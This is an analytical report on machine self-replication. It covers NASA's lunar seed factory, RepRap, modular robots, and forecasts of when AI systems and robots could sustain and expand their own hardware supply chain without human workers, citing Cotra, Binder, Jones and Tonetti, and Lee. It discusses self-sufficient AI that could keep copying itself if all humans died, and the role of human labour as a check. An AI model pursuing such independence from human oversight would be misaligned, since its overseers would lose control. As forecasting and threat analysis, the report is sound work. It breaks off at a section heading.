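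John von Neumann gave a rigorous proof only for an abstract self-copying machine, a pattern on an infinite grid whose squares can each be in one of 29 states. The proof shows that self-copying is logically possible, but it doesn't cover the physical work of building a machine, such as refining metal or tightening screws.

Richard Laing later showed that a machine could copy itself without a stored description by inspecting itself part by part. Freitas and Gilbreath recommend von Neumann's method for real systems, because the alternatives are mostly more complex. Self-inspection would still be useful for repairs, because a machine could compare its present state with its original description.

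### NASA's seed factory for the Moon

The NASA team met for ten weeks in the summer of 1980. It proposed landing a "seed" factory of 100 tonnes on the Moon, roughly the payload of four Apollo missions. The seed would work as follows:

1. Robots set up a small solar array, place navigation beacons and level the ground.
2. Five paving robots melt lunar soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. This takes a working year. Other robots meanwhile unpack the factory, which forms a disc 120 metres across under a canopy of solar cells.
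3. Mining robots dig soil from a circular pit around the factory.
4. A chemical plant separates the minerals and extracts metals and other elements, partly with hydrofluoric acid.
5. A fabrication section casts parts from basalt, aluminium and iron, and lasers finish the precise ones.
6. Assembly robots put the parts together to enlarge the factory or build another seed.

| Part of the seed | Estimated mass (kg) |
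|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15,300–76,400 |
| Solar canopy | 22,000 |
| Fabrication | 137–20,400 |
| Paving robots | 12,000 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | 6,083–7,150 |
| Mining robots | 4,400 |
| Central computer | 2,200 |
| Navigation beacons | 1,000 |
| Total | 63,100–145,600 |

The team chose 100 tonnes as a trial value before making these estimates. The lower total is too optimistic because it includes only 137 kilograms for the whole fabrication section, while the same table lists 3,000 kilograms for electronics alone. Even 3,000 kilograms is small for a plant that has to make chips. Intel's lithography machine in Oregon weighs more than the entire seed, although a lunar factory could use much simpler chips.

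### Errors in the growth schedule

The team also assumed that a seed could produce its own mass in one working year, and the growth figures depend on that assumption. Each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle during the two-week lunar night.

| Working years | Calendar years | Output with ordinary doubling (tonnes a year) | Output with "fast" growth (tonnes a year) |
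|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,600 | 8,300 |
| 10 | 20 | 51,200 | 1,236,700 |
| 18 | 36 | 13,107,200 | 3,686,551,700 |

In their text, Freitas and Gilbreath put annual output at about a million tonnes after "just 10 years" and more than four billion after 18. The first figure holds only for fast growth over 20 calendar years; ordinary doubling gives one twenty-fourth as much. The second is higher than even the table's fast-growth column allows. The text also gives the annual output of N factories as 100 × log₂(N) tonnes, which would be 900 tonnes for 512 factories. The table correctly uses 100 × N, which gives 51,200 tonnes.

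In the fast version, all existing factories work together on the next one, so N factories finish it in 1/N of a year. The time to reach N factories is then:

T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

This requires the work to divide perfectly among any number of factories. By the tenth working year, more than 12,000 factories working together would have to finish a new 100-tonne factory about every 43 minutes. Ordinary doubling is more credible, though it still assumes that a factory can copy itself in one year.

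### What the lunar factory would import

Closure, the share of its own needs that a system can supply, takes three forms in the NASA study. A factory has matter closure if it can make all its materials and parts, energy closure if it can power the work, and information closure if it can control the work without outside direction.

Energy looks like the least difficult requirement. The nominal seed needs 1.7 megawatts, about as much as one of NVIDIA's seven-rack containers, and would make its own solar cells. Describing the seed takes 272 billion bits (34 gigabytes) of data, more than a third of which is a map of the landing site. Storing that much data is easy now, but writing software to run and repair the factory would be far harder.

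Matter closure is difficult because every machine that fills a gap may contain parts the factory cannot make. Suppose a factory starts with N kinds of part, and making each kind requires r new kinds on average. The total is then:

total kinds of part = N ÷ (1 − r)

If the factory starts with 1,000 kinds, it needs 2,000 when r is 0.5 and 100,000 when r is 0.99. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro argued that the list must end because all the world's machines contain a finite number of parts. That is true, but the resulting factory could be as large as the world's industry. Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledge that nobody knows the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

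The team did calculate how much soil the factory would have to process. For each chemical element:

kilograms of soil per kilogram of product = share of the element in the product ÷ (share in the soil × extraction efficiency)

At the study's efficiency of 93 percent, each kilogram of a machine that is 30 percent aluminium takes about five kilograms of lunar soil to supply the aluminium. If the machine is also 1 percent copper, each kilogram takes about 750 kilograms of soil to supply the copper, because copper is very rare in lunar soil. The design therefore uses aluminium wire with basalt insulation.

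Using common elements greatly reduces the amount of soil a factory needs to copy itself. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. The team's design uses 18 elements and needs 45 kilograms, or 4,500 tonnes of soil for a 100-tonne copy. With either mix, 14 kilograms or less is enough for 90 percent closure, so most of the soil is needed for the last 10 percent. These figures cover only the supply of chemical elements, such as silicon, and not the ability to make parts from them, such as chips.

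The team considered it cheaper in the near term to import 4 to 10 percent of the mass as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. That range comes from earlier studies of space factories that did not copy themselves, so it was not measured for the lunar design.

Even a small imported share becomes a problem as the system grows, because the imports double along with the factories. If the share is 5 percent, the first copy needs five tonnes from Earth. Going from 256 factories to 512 requires 1,280 tonnes within one working year, nearly 13 times the mass of the original seed.

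*Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes a lunar factory that cannot fully copy itself at first but makes more of its own equipment over time. Like the earlier lunar factory, it has not been built. People on Earth would initially control it remotely. The paper's simple model requires landing as little as 12 tonnes on the Moon over about 20 years and ends with between 156 and 40,000 tonnes of equipment. The wide range shows how much such forecasts depend on their assumptions.

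### RepRap, a printer that prints its own plastic parts

RepRap, a project that began in 2004 and had its research base at the University of Bath, built a 3D printer that melts a plastic thread and lays it down in thin layers. Printing suits self-copying because it needs little force, whereas a machine that cuts metal needs a heavy base to resist vibration and would have to make that base too.

The RepRap printer makes 48 percent of its own parts by number, according to Jones and colleagues, not counting nuts, bolts and washers. These fasteners make up 73 percent of all parts, and counting them lowers the printer's share to 13 percent. Some owners replaced the ball bearings with plain bearings, which raised the share excluding fasteners from 48 to 57 percent. RepRap's website gives 70 percent, perhaps for a later version.

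The printed share is also small by mass. The second version, Mendel, weighs seven kilograms and has about 1.1 litres of printed parts. These weigh roughly 0.9 to 1.4 kilograms, or 13 to 20 percent of the machine, allowing for the type of plastic and the air spaces inside them. Owners have to buy the motors, electronics, steel rods, belts and plastic filament. The project hoped to print its own circuitry, but not its chips.

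People also do all the assembly. The Engineer's *Machine copies itself* reported that Vik Olliver, a team member in New Zealand, printed and assembled the parts for the first copy. In May 2008 that copy made one of its own parts, a belt tensioner, in about 20 minutes. Sells, in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, treats this as evidence that copies do not get worse with each generation. One small part is weak evidence, especially as a person has to adjust each new printer with callipers. NASA's team had proposed a stricter "fertility test", in which the copy has to build a complete copy of itself.

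The number of these printers grew from four at the start of 2008 to an estimated 4,500 two and a half years later, equivalent to doubling every three months. Printing one set of parts takes 60 to 75 hours at the published speed, so people's time and interest probably limited growth more than printing speed did. The total includes printers that companies built from laser-cut parts, so it is unclear how many of the 4,500 came from other RepRaps.

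Printing copies of a printer soon stopped making economic sense. According to Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016), only a tiny fraction of owners print other printers, because a mass-produced one costs much less. Some enthusiasts continued, and Hackaday's *The Most Self Replicating RepRap Yet* (2015) describes Snappy, a snap-together printer whose structural parts are almost entirely printed. A higher share of printed parts does not by itself make a printer cheaper or easier to copy.

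### Robots that assemble robots

Other projects give the machine finished parts and test whether it can join them. In the 1950s Lionel and Roger Penrose made wooden blocks that, when shaken in a tray, hooked together into copies of a pair that was already joined. In 2003 Suthakorn and colleagues built a robot that assembled a copy of itself in 135 seconds, using finished subassemblies and three purpose-built assembly stations. In 2005 Zykov and colleagues built a stack of motorised cubes that could make another stack if people supplied more cubes.

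A group at MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms builds both structures and robots from standard lattice blocks. The robots crawl over the lattice and add blocks. Each block fits only in a regular position, so a robot can correct itself at every step and small errors do not add up. In *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (2022), Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues proposed that such robots could also assemble more robots, including larger ones. *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2025), also from the centre, concentrates on large structures. The group does not appear to have shown a full cycle in which robots build a robot that then builds another without help. Even in such a cycle, the blocks, motors and electronics would come from outside.

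Columbia University's project is the most thoroughly reported of these. Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Metabolism*, describe robots made of identical bars called Truss Links. Each bar is 28 centimetres long, can stretch to 43 centimetres and has a magnet at each end that grips other bars from almost any angle. The bars combine in stages:

1. Six separate bars form a triangle and a three-pointed star.
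2. These join to make a flat diamond with a tail.
3. The diamond crawls off a ledge, leans against an obstacle and folds into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base.
4. The tetrahedron picks up a seventh bar and uses it as a walking stick, which makes it 66.5 percent faster on a gentle slope.

In "robot metabolism", robots grow by adding parts from their surroundings or from other robots. Wyder and colleagues require that a robot get physical help only from robots made of the same components, and that people supply only energy and such components. The rules allow a person to steer the robots, and in every physical experiment an operator controlled them from a keyboard, sometimes by starting pre-programmed movements.

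Folding the diamond was still difficult. The team made 37 attempts while it adjusted the obstacle and the carpet and the operator learned the controls. The first success came on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment. In another experiment, a finished robot reached through a slot and lifted other bars so that they could form a tetrahedron. This worked in three of ten attempts after the last change to the equipment. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

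Wyder and colleagues simulated the bars moving at random in 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each. The flat diamond appeared in 44.3 percent of runs, but the tetrahedron never did. They may be right that it would eventually form by chance, but these results suggest a chance below about 0.15 percent per run, or an average wait of more than nine days.

The most practical result was a repair. When a bar's battery runs low, the bar contracts and releases its magnets. In one demonstration, a robot latched on to a spare bar and dropped a "dead" one, which rolled down the slope. About six minutes later, the robot was walking with the replacement. An operator also steered this repair, and the robot replaced a whole module rather than the failed component inside it.

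### Complex parts make copying easy

These systems differ most in what people supply:

| System | Supplied from outside | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suthakorn's robot | Finished subassemblies | Assembles a copy | Make the subassemblies and the assembly stations |
| Columbia's Truss Links | Complete motorised modules | Moves, joins and drops modules | Build the modules and steer them |
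| MIT's assembler robots | Lattice blocks, motors, electronics | Places blocks | Make the blocks and robot parts |
| RepRap | Plastic thread, motors, electronics, metal parts | Prints plastic parts | Make the other parts, assemble and adjust the printer |
| NASA's lunar factory (never built) | Soil, sunlight and possibly 4–10% imported parts | Everything from mining to assembly | Design it, and supply any imports |

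The robots in the first two rows can join finished parts, while RepRap can make some parts but not join them. No project in the table has built a machine that can both make and join all the parts of a complete copy.

An extreme example from the NASA study shows why assembly alone proves little about a machine's ability to copy itself. Each robot arm in a row is complete except for a fuse. The first arm inserts a fuse into its neighbour, which starts working and does the same for the next. Each arm has "reproduced", but the factory that built the arms did nearly all the work. Freitas and Gilbreath suggest measuring the difficulty of copying by the length of the shortest program that can carry it out. Turning soil into a robot takes an enormously longer program than inserting a fuse.

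Truss Links are much closer to the fuse end of this scale than to the soil end. Each one costs more than 200 dollars in materials and contains motors, batteries and a controller made by other industries. The same test applies to a humanoid robot that might one day assemble other humanoids from finished joints.

NASA's team planned to move along this scale in four phases. A robot would first copy itself from supplied parts, then assemble other products too, then make the parts from metal bars and sheets, and finally start from ore. The team expected the third phase to be much harder than the first two, because the robot would also have to build the machines that make the parts. Most experiments in the forty years since then belong to the first phase.

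### Does anything have complete closure?

Complete closure may be an unfair standard, since hardly any organism meets it. Jones and colleagues argue this using the example of clover, which needs bees to reproduce. They consider independence a sensible aim for a machine on another world, but not for one on Earth. RepRap was therefore meant to rely on people in the same way. People would help it reproduce, and it would make useful plastic goods for them, much as clover provides bees with nectar. The first set of parts that a RepRap owner printed for sale went to two Canadians, who paid with a case of beer.

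Freitas and Gilbreath compare the lunar factory with a human body, which would need more than 107,000 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of its mass. That figure seems to depend on iodine and to assume hundreds of times more iodine than a body contains. Carbon and hydrogen alone would still require about 2,000 kilograms of soil per kilogram of body mass. People can live on Earth because other organisms have already concentrated the elements people need.

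The argument holds for single machines, since a robot factory can buy its bearings if the bearing factory can also run without people. But organisms are less dependent than the argument suggests. Many photosynthetic bacteria make all their complex molecules from water, air and dissolved minerals, which is much closer to NASA's last phase than any machine has come.

The comparison with clover also leaves out that bees make more bees, so clover and bees together can continue without human help. RepRap depends on people to assemble the printers and run the factories that supply the motors and chips. Industry as a whole does make all of its own machines, as Freitas and Gilbreath point out, but only with its workers included.

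### Jobs that people keep

- Performing steps. People assemble RepRap printers and make the modules for Columbia's and MIT's robots. Only the lunar factory would do everything itself, and it exists only on paper.
- Watching. Columbia's operator follows every attempt and chooses the movements. RepRap printers can work for hours on their own once an owner has started them.
- Recovering from failures. Columbia's robots can sometimes rejoin after a fall, but several attempts failed when bars rolled out of reach. RepRap owners have to deal with prints that warp or jam.
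- Maintaining machines. A RepRap can print spare plastic parts, which its owner then fits. Truss Link robots can replace a dead module, but people have to repair or recharge it.
- Engineering and direction. People designed all these machines and, for Columbia's robots, also the ledges, slots and slopes that made the folding and lifting possible. RepRap's users improve the printer by sharing new designs online.

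## What a self-sustaining hardware loop would need

Hardware production could run without people even if no single machine could copy itself. A network of mines, power plants, factories, robots and data centres would be enough, as long as machines did all the work and the network made everything it used up. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests AI systems, uses this idea as a forecasting milestone. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, she defined self-sufficient AI as AI systems and supporting infrastructure that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

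A network could fall well short of this and still do a great deal without people. Keeping existing hardware running is much easier than replacing it as it wears out, and replacing it is easier than expanding the stock.

### Running, replacing and expanding

To keep existing hardware running, machines have to supply power and cooling and replace failed parts. With enough spares, they could do this for years without a factory, but the spares would eventually run out.

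The network also needs factories, and everything that supplies them, to replace worn-out hardware, though they only have to produce it as fast as it wears out. A one-gigawatt site with 4,300 racks that each last five years needs 860 new racks a year.

Expansion requires more of everything. If equipment lasts T years on average and the stock grows at a rate g, then:

production needed to expand ÷ production needed to replace = 1 + g × T

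For a stock that doubles every year, the growth rate g is ln 2, or about 0.69. Racks that last five years then require about 4.5 times as much production as they would if the stock stayed constant, which raises the site's initial needs from 860 racks a year to more than 3,800. Lithography machines that last 20 years require almost 15 times as much. Expansion therefore increases production needs by the largest factor for durable equipment, which is often also the hardest to make.

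Cotra points out that AI systems could at first multiply without new hardware by making their code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once they ran out of efficiency gains, they would have to build more hardware. Over longer periods, they would also have to find new sources of power and raw materials and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

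| Requirement | To keep running | To replace | To expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Operate and repair power plants and the grid | Make new panels, turbines and transformers | Build power plants as fast as factories |
| Materials | Coolant, lubricants and fuel | A steady supply of metals, silicon, gases and plastics | New mines, often with poorer ore |
| Components | Spares from stock | Factories for chips, motors and bearings | More of those factories |
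| Tools | Test equipment and grippers | Service for chip-making machines and machine tools, and a few new ones | Large numbers of new ones |
| Repair | Data centres, power plants and the robots themselves | Also factories and mines | Also new types of equipment with unfamiliar faults |
| Transport | From the store to the rack | Between suppliers on several continents | New vehicles, roads and ports |
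| Engineering and direction | Diagnose faults and ration spares | Find substitutes for missing parts and materials | Choose sites, design plants and revise products |

Nobody knows how many people now do the work in this table. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a discussion between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that the present AI population needs tens of millions of people, and Lee did not object. *Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay on the Industrial Revolution, calls labour's share of today's AI supply chain its most uncertain variable, because researchers have done no serious work on it.

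### A simple model of robots that build robots

The model below is illustrative. It assumes that robots can do every job in the chain and that the supply of robot labour is the only limit on growth. It uses three quantities:

- h is the work a robot does in a year, measured in hours of equivalent human work.
- T is the number of years a robot lasts.
- L is the number of hours of human-equivalent work that one new robot requires, including upstream work such as mining and chip-making, and the upkeep of the factories.

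Each robot does enough work in a year to produce h/L new robots. Meanwhile, roughly 1/T of the existing robots wear out, so:

growth rate = h/L − 1/T

Over its life, a robot does h × T hours of work. If that is more than L, the robots can replace themselves with work left over for growth, and the stock doubles in a time equal to ln 2 divided by the growth rate. If it is less than L, the stock shrinks, whatever its initial size.

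Suppose a robot runs for 6,000 hours a year and lasts three years, and a new one takes 2,000 hours of work:

| Productivity compared with a person | Effective hours a year | Growth rate per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6,000 | 2.67 | Doubles in about 3 months |
| 50% | 3,000 | 1.17 | Doubles in about 7 months |
| 25% | 1,500 | 0.42 | Doubles in about 20 months |
| 15% | 900 | 0.12 | Doubles in about 6 years |
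| 10% | 600 | −0.03 | Shrinks by about 3% a year |

The break-even point is 11 percent of human productivity. Near that point, small improvements can determine whether the stock of robots grows or shrinks. If robots working at 10 percent of human productivity lasted four years instead of three, the stock would grow, although it would take 14 years to double.

Half of human productivity may be too high a figure for the model, which uses an average over every job in the chain. UBTech gave that figure in January 2026 as the upper limit for its Walker S2, but only for work that the robot can already do. A few difficult jobs can greatly lower the average. Suppose a robot takes twice as long as a person on 90 percent of the work and 50 times as long on the rest. The whole job then takes 6.8 times as long (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50), which is a productivity of 15 percent. The doubling time rises from seven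 months to more than six years.

The value of L is just as uncertain. A robot's price covers wages, profits and taxes along its supply chain, so dividing it by an hourly wage gives a rough estimate of the work involved. Hyperscale Data planned to pay $94,000 for each Agibot humanoid, which is equivalent to about 3,100 hours of work at $30 an hour or 9,400 hours at $10. A robot half as productive as a human does the equivalent of 9,000 human hours of work in three years, so the stock of robots would grow if each took 3,100 hours to build and slowly shrink if each took 9,400.

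The model also assumes that every robot builds more robots. Robots that repair data centres or build chip plants support the loop but do not increase the number of robots. If half of all robots do this other work, the doubling time at 50 percent productivity rises from seven months to 20.

### When people still have to do some of the work

Human work puts a ceiling on growth even if robots do the rest very quickly. Suppose people do all the work in a production chain until machines take over 90 percent of it. If the number of workers stays fixed and all of them move to the remaining 10 percent, they can support at most ten times the original output:

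maximum output ÷ original output = 1 ÷ share of the work that people must do

With a doubling time of seven months, output would reach that ceiling in about two years. After that, each doubling would require machines to take over half the work people still did.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses the same arithmetic to argue for optimism about growth. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he calculates that if people must do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. He expects machines to be able to do the remaining tasks by then.

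This assumes that workers can move freely to the tasks that remain, but few warehouse workers could quickly learn to align the mirrors of a lithography machine. If only some workers have the right skills, the most that output can multiply by is the share of workers who can do the remaining tasks divided by the share of the work those tasks represent. If a fifth of the workforce can do the last tenth of the work, output can at most double. If only the people who already do that work are able to do it, output cannot rise until others have trained.

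Location causes a similar problem. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile where machines do 99 percent of the work, but somebody still has to be there to do the other 1 percent. Fibre cables in crawl spaces and on telephone poles also need people on site. He therefore thinks even a highly automated economy would need far more than a few thousand people.

### Altman's million robots and Forethought's three phases

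In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, imagined people making the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way". He wrote that if those robots could then run the whole supply chain, from digging up minerals to driving trucks and operating factories, they could build more robots, chip plants and data centres, and progress would become much faster. He also wrote that robots able to build other robots "aren't that far off".

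The conclusion follows from the premise, but the premise assumes that almost all the hard problems are solved. A million robots may also be too few. At half of human productivity and 6,000 hours a year, they would do the work of about 1.5 million people who each work 2,000 hours. If 20 million people sustain today's AI systems, a figure within Cotra's guess, replacing them would take about 13 million robots. If each robot lasted three years, 4.4 million would wear out every year. UBTech's plant would need a century to build a million robots at its claimed capacity, and Tesla would need about a year if it reached the 20,000 a week that Musk wants.

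Forethought, a research organisation, made a longer case in a 2025 essay on what it calls the industrial explosion. In a later conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide this explosion into three phases. First AI directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce themselves without people, and finally machines build products with atomic precision.

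The early phase doesn't need better robots. An AI system could watch through cameras worn by workers and tell them what to do through earpieces. This would raise output if workers now lose much of their time to poor planning or lack of skill, but the number of workers would still limit output.

Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week. In the simple model, robots that work around the clock at human productivity and last three years could double in number every week only if each new robot took about 240 hours of work to build, including all upstream work. The loop would also have to turn new materials into working factories within days. Conventional factories cannot do that, so weekly doubling belongs to the last phase and depends on a kind of manufacturing that does not yet exist.

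### How Binder gets a doubling time of about a year

Binder's estimate is the most detailed, and he deliberately assumes no new technology beyond AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. He argues that this AI could also operate robots, because remote jobs already include real-time control and spatial reasoning. He calculates how fast an economy without human workers could grow using 2017 production methods.

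The data come from the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry uses. For an economy with only one industry, the calculation would be:

growth rate = (1 − a − d) ÷ k

Here a is the value of the inputs that go into one dollar of output, d is the cost of replacing the equipment that wears out in the process, and k is the value of the equipment and buildings needed to produce one dollar of output a year. If a is 50 cents and d is 10 cents, 40 cents remain to invest. If k is 60 cents, the economy grows at 0.67 a year and doubles in just over a year. Binder solves the equivalent equations for all industries together and finds the mix that grows fastest, which contains far more machinery and metal production than today's economy.

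Binder's technical post, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, adds several complications. Robot bodies cost 30,000 dollars each, new equipment takes a month to come into use, buildings take six months, and mining needs twice as much capital as now. He revised the post in May 2026 to make the costs of robots and computing more realistic, which lowered the growth rates moderately:

| How factories run | Everything reinvested | Some output consumed |
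|---|---|---|
| At the pace of a national emergency | Doubles in 1.2 years | Doubles in 2.2 years |
| 168 hours a week | Doubles in 9 months | Doubles in 1.2 years |

Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of its output. Extra factories are of little use without workers to staff them. Binder argues that owners would reinvest far more if robots could staff them.

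Binder's result also provides a check on the simple model, in which robots as productive as people doubled in about three months. To match his 1.2 years, each new robot would have to require about 6,500 hours of work instead of 2,000. Much of the difference comes from power plants, buildings and construction delays, which are easy to leave out of a model that counts only the robots' own labour.

The cost of robots has little effect on how fast the economy could grow. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing power, the economy would still double in just over two years at today's factory hours. This is because robots and chips are a small part of the capital that industry needs, most of which is ordinary machinery and buildings.

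Getting started would take longer than these figures suggest, because the existing economy has few robots and the machine tools that could make more are scarce. Binder expects total production to take several years to double once suitable AI arrives. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two.

### Materials and chips in the growth estimate

Mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in mining costs slow Binder's economy little. Miners now extract copper ore with a grade of about 0.5 percent. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times as large, the grade would fall to about 0.15 percent and each tonne of copper would need 3.3 times as much mining equipment. Below roughly 0.1 percent, copper atoms are dispersed in ordinary rock and become enormously more expensive to extract. Aluminium could replace copper in most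 electrical uses, though its wires have to be thicker.

Oil is a more serious limit, because building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants could replace fossil fuels, but at present costs they would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

Chips may be the weakest part of the estimate. In the comments on Binder's post, one reader argued that leading-edge chip production is very complex and has long lead times, and that more money might not make it grow quickly enough. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital involved, and that a larger chip sector could compensate for long lead times. But he said he had not investigated this in detail, and that a broader industry category might hide a bottleneck.

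That concession matters because input-output tables record average purchases, so a dollar spent on a mirror that only Carl Zeiss can make counts much like any other dollar spent on optical equipment. If ASML kept growing at the 30 percent it plans for 2027, its capacity for standard EUV machines would double every 2.6 years, while Binder's whole economy would double in about one year. ASML could probably grow faster with a robot workforce, but it would first need robots that can do its specialists' work. Older kinds of chip would be easier to scale up, as another reader suggested, and might be good enough to control many robots.

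Binder thinks his figures are more likely to be too low than too high. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* discusses changes that could raise them, such as leaving out equipment needed only for human workers or bringing average factories up to the standard of the best.

Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is, as a comment accompanying Forethought's 2026 podcast interview with him fairly notes. His calculation assumes that AI and robots have already learned to do every necessary job, so it cannot show when, or whether, they will.

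### Why many economists expect slower growth

Economists often start from the tasks that machines cannot yet do. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model production as a large set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another, so more welding does not make up for missing inspections. The slowest tasks, which they call weak links, hold back everything else.

The degree to which one task can replace another is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is below 1 in their model. If machines suddenly provided unlimited amounts of tasks that make up a share s of costs, while all other tasks stayed at their present level, then:

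new output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 percent. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Conversable Economist's summary of a journal article by the economist Charles Jones, reports that output would rise by 19 percent if AI replaced all cognitive labour, or half of all economic inputs. That matches a σ of about 0.2 in the formula. With a σ of 0.5, output would double, so the result depends heavily on a number that economists find hard to measure.

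It also depends on what happens to the people whose work AI takes over. Jones's formula keeps all other tasks at their present level, whereas Binder lets those people move to the remaining tasks and do more of them. Jones's approach is more realistic for the first few years, because an office worker cannot quickly become a chip-plant technician. Binder's becomes more plausible as people retrain.

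Jones and Tonetti fit their model to American data and let automation spread gradually. Output per person is only 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would be without the acceleration, and 19 percent higher by 2060. Growth eventually rises to at least 5 percent a year in every scenario they consider. It becomes explosive if machines take over every task, but later falls back to the slow rate at which people become more productive if people have to keep doing a small set of tasks forever. The two cases look very similar for the next 75 years.

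History strongly supports this view. A desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year. The forecast is less certain, and Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how much of each industry is automated.

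Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects mainly to the pace of automation in Jones and Tonetti's model. Their fastest scenario reaches 13 percent growth by 2040, enough to double the economy in under six years. The blog's author expects at least 30 percent by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than they are willing to consider. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) finds that the two sides differ largely over how seriously weak links constrain growth.

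There is more agreement about complete automation. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all production work and so reproduce themselves, even if research were not automated. The dispute is therefore mainly over how quickly machines can take over the last tasks.

A hardware loop could also grow quickly while the whole economy grows slowly. If a fully automated sector started at 1 percent of the economy's output and doubled every year, it would take almost seven years to match the size of today's economy. For the first three or four years, national statistics would show little of this growth.

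### Dexterous hands, durable joints and unwritten knowledge

Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, doubts that humanoid robots will soon do the remaining physical tasks. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that today's machines will not become dexterous despite the hundreds of millions of dollars, or perhaps billions, that companies are spending on training them. He expects there to be plenty of robots called humanoids in 15 years, but thinks they will look like neither people nor today's models. Fortune reported in February 2026 that Brooks called the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

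Touch is central to Brooks's argument. As the interviewer in Cotra and Lee's discussion summarised it, engineers lack sensors that can record the signals guiding a human hand, so they cannot collect the data robots would need to learn from. People who disagree point to self-driving cars, which make up for imperfect cameras with radar and lidar. Robot hands might likewise combine several simple sensors.

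Binder replies that work needs less dexterity than Brooks assumes. People with a split-hook prosthesis, two rigid fingers with no sense of touch, have farmed and welded, and operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. This is good evidence that fairly simple machines can do skilled work under intelligent control, but weaker evidence that they can do it quickly, because employers use remote manipulators where people cannot go and accept slower work. In the simple model, a robot fleet that works at less than a ninth of human speed cannot replace itself. Binder also expects factories to change their tools and processes to suit robots, as NVIDIA did with the Vera Rubin tray.

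Brooks is also sceptical about costs. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes his argument that machines which move real loads cannot shrink as computer chips did, so their price might eventually fall by a factor of four, "perhaps, just perhaps". A fourfold reduction would cut the price of the 94,000-dollar Agibot robot to 23,500 dollars, below Binder's 30,000. Brooks and Binder may therefore disagree more about what the robots will be able to do than about their cost.

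Lee worries more about durability. He describes a robot that must return to the factory every week because its elbow motor wears out. At half of human productivity, a robot does about 58 hours of human-equivalent work in a week. If the weekly repair takes 20 of those hours, the doubling time rises from seven months to 13. If robots were beyond repair after a week, the robot stock would collapse. Lee is cautious because the delivery robots he saw working well on a university campus six years earlier have spread much more slowly than he expected.

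He also thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production, because so much of the knowledge exists only in the experience of particular workers. ASML's need to reverse-engineer its own older machines makes this plausible. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this work because automating it would be profitable, and that more capable AI could rediscover missing knowledge by experiment. The second answer matters more for rare faults that no training data cover, but experiments on real wafers take months.

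These disagreements lead to very different forecasts. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee's median forecast is 50 years, with less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years and a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. Cotra's forecast includes a route that doesn't need humanoid robots, in which highly intelligent AI designs small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it might require technologies that take decades to develop.

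In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra defined three levels that machines could reach in any industry:

- Adequacy: machines can produce at least some output after all the people leave.
- Parity: removing the machines would slow the industry more than removing the people.
- Supremacy: the industry would produce more without people.

She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later and supremacy within another year. She thinks the resulting AI would learn physical skills from far less data, and would then mainly need enough robots to make its own hardware. She also observed that every major industry would still stop producing if people left. That is true of the factories in this report, including FANUC's, which can run without people for a weekend but not for a year.

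Cotra and Lee largely agree on what evidence would change their minds. Both would watch how many humanoid robots companies build and how good the robots' hands are, and Lee pays particular attention to cost and ease of repair. If specialised robots improve rapidly while humanoids remain rare, Lee would conclude that people are likely to keep an essential role. Cotra would also count automation by specialised machines as progress.

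### How much protection human labour provides

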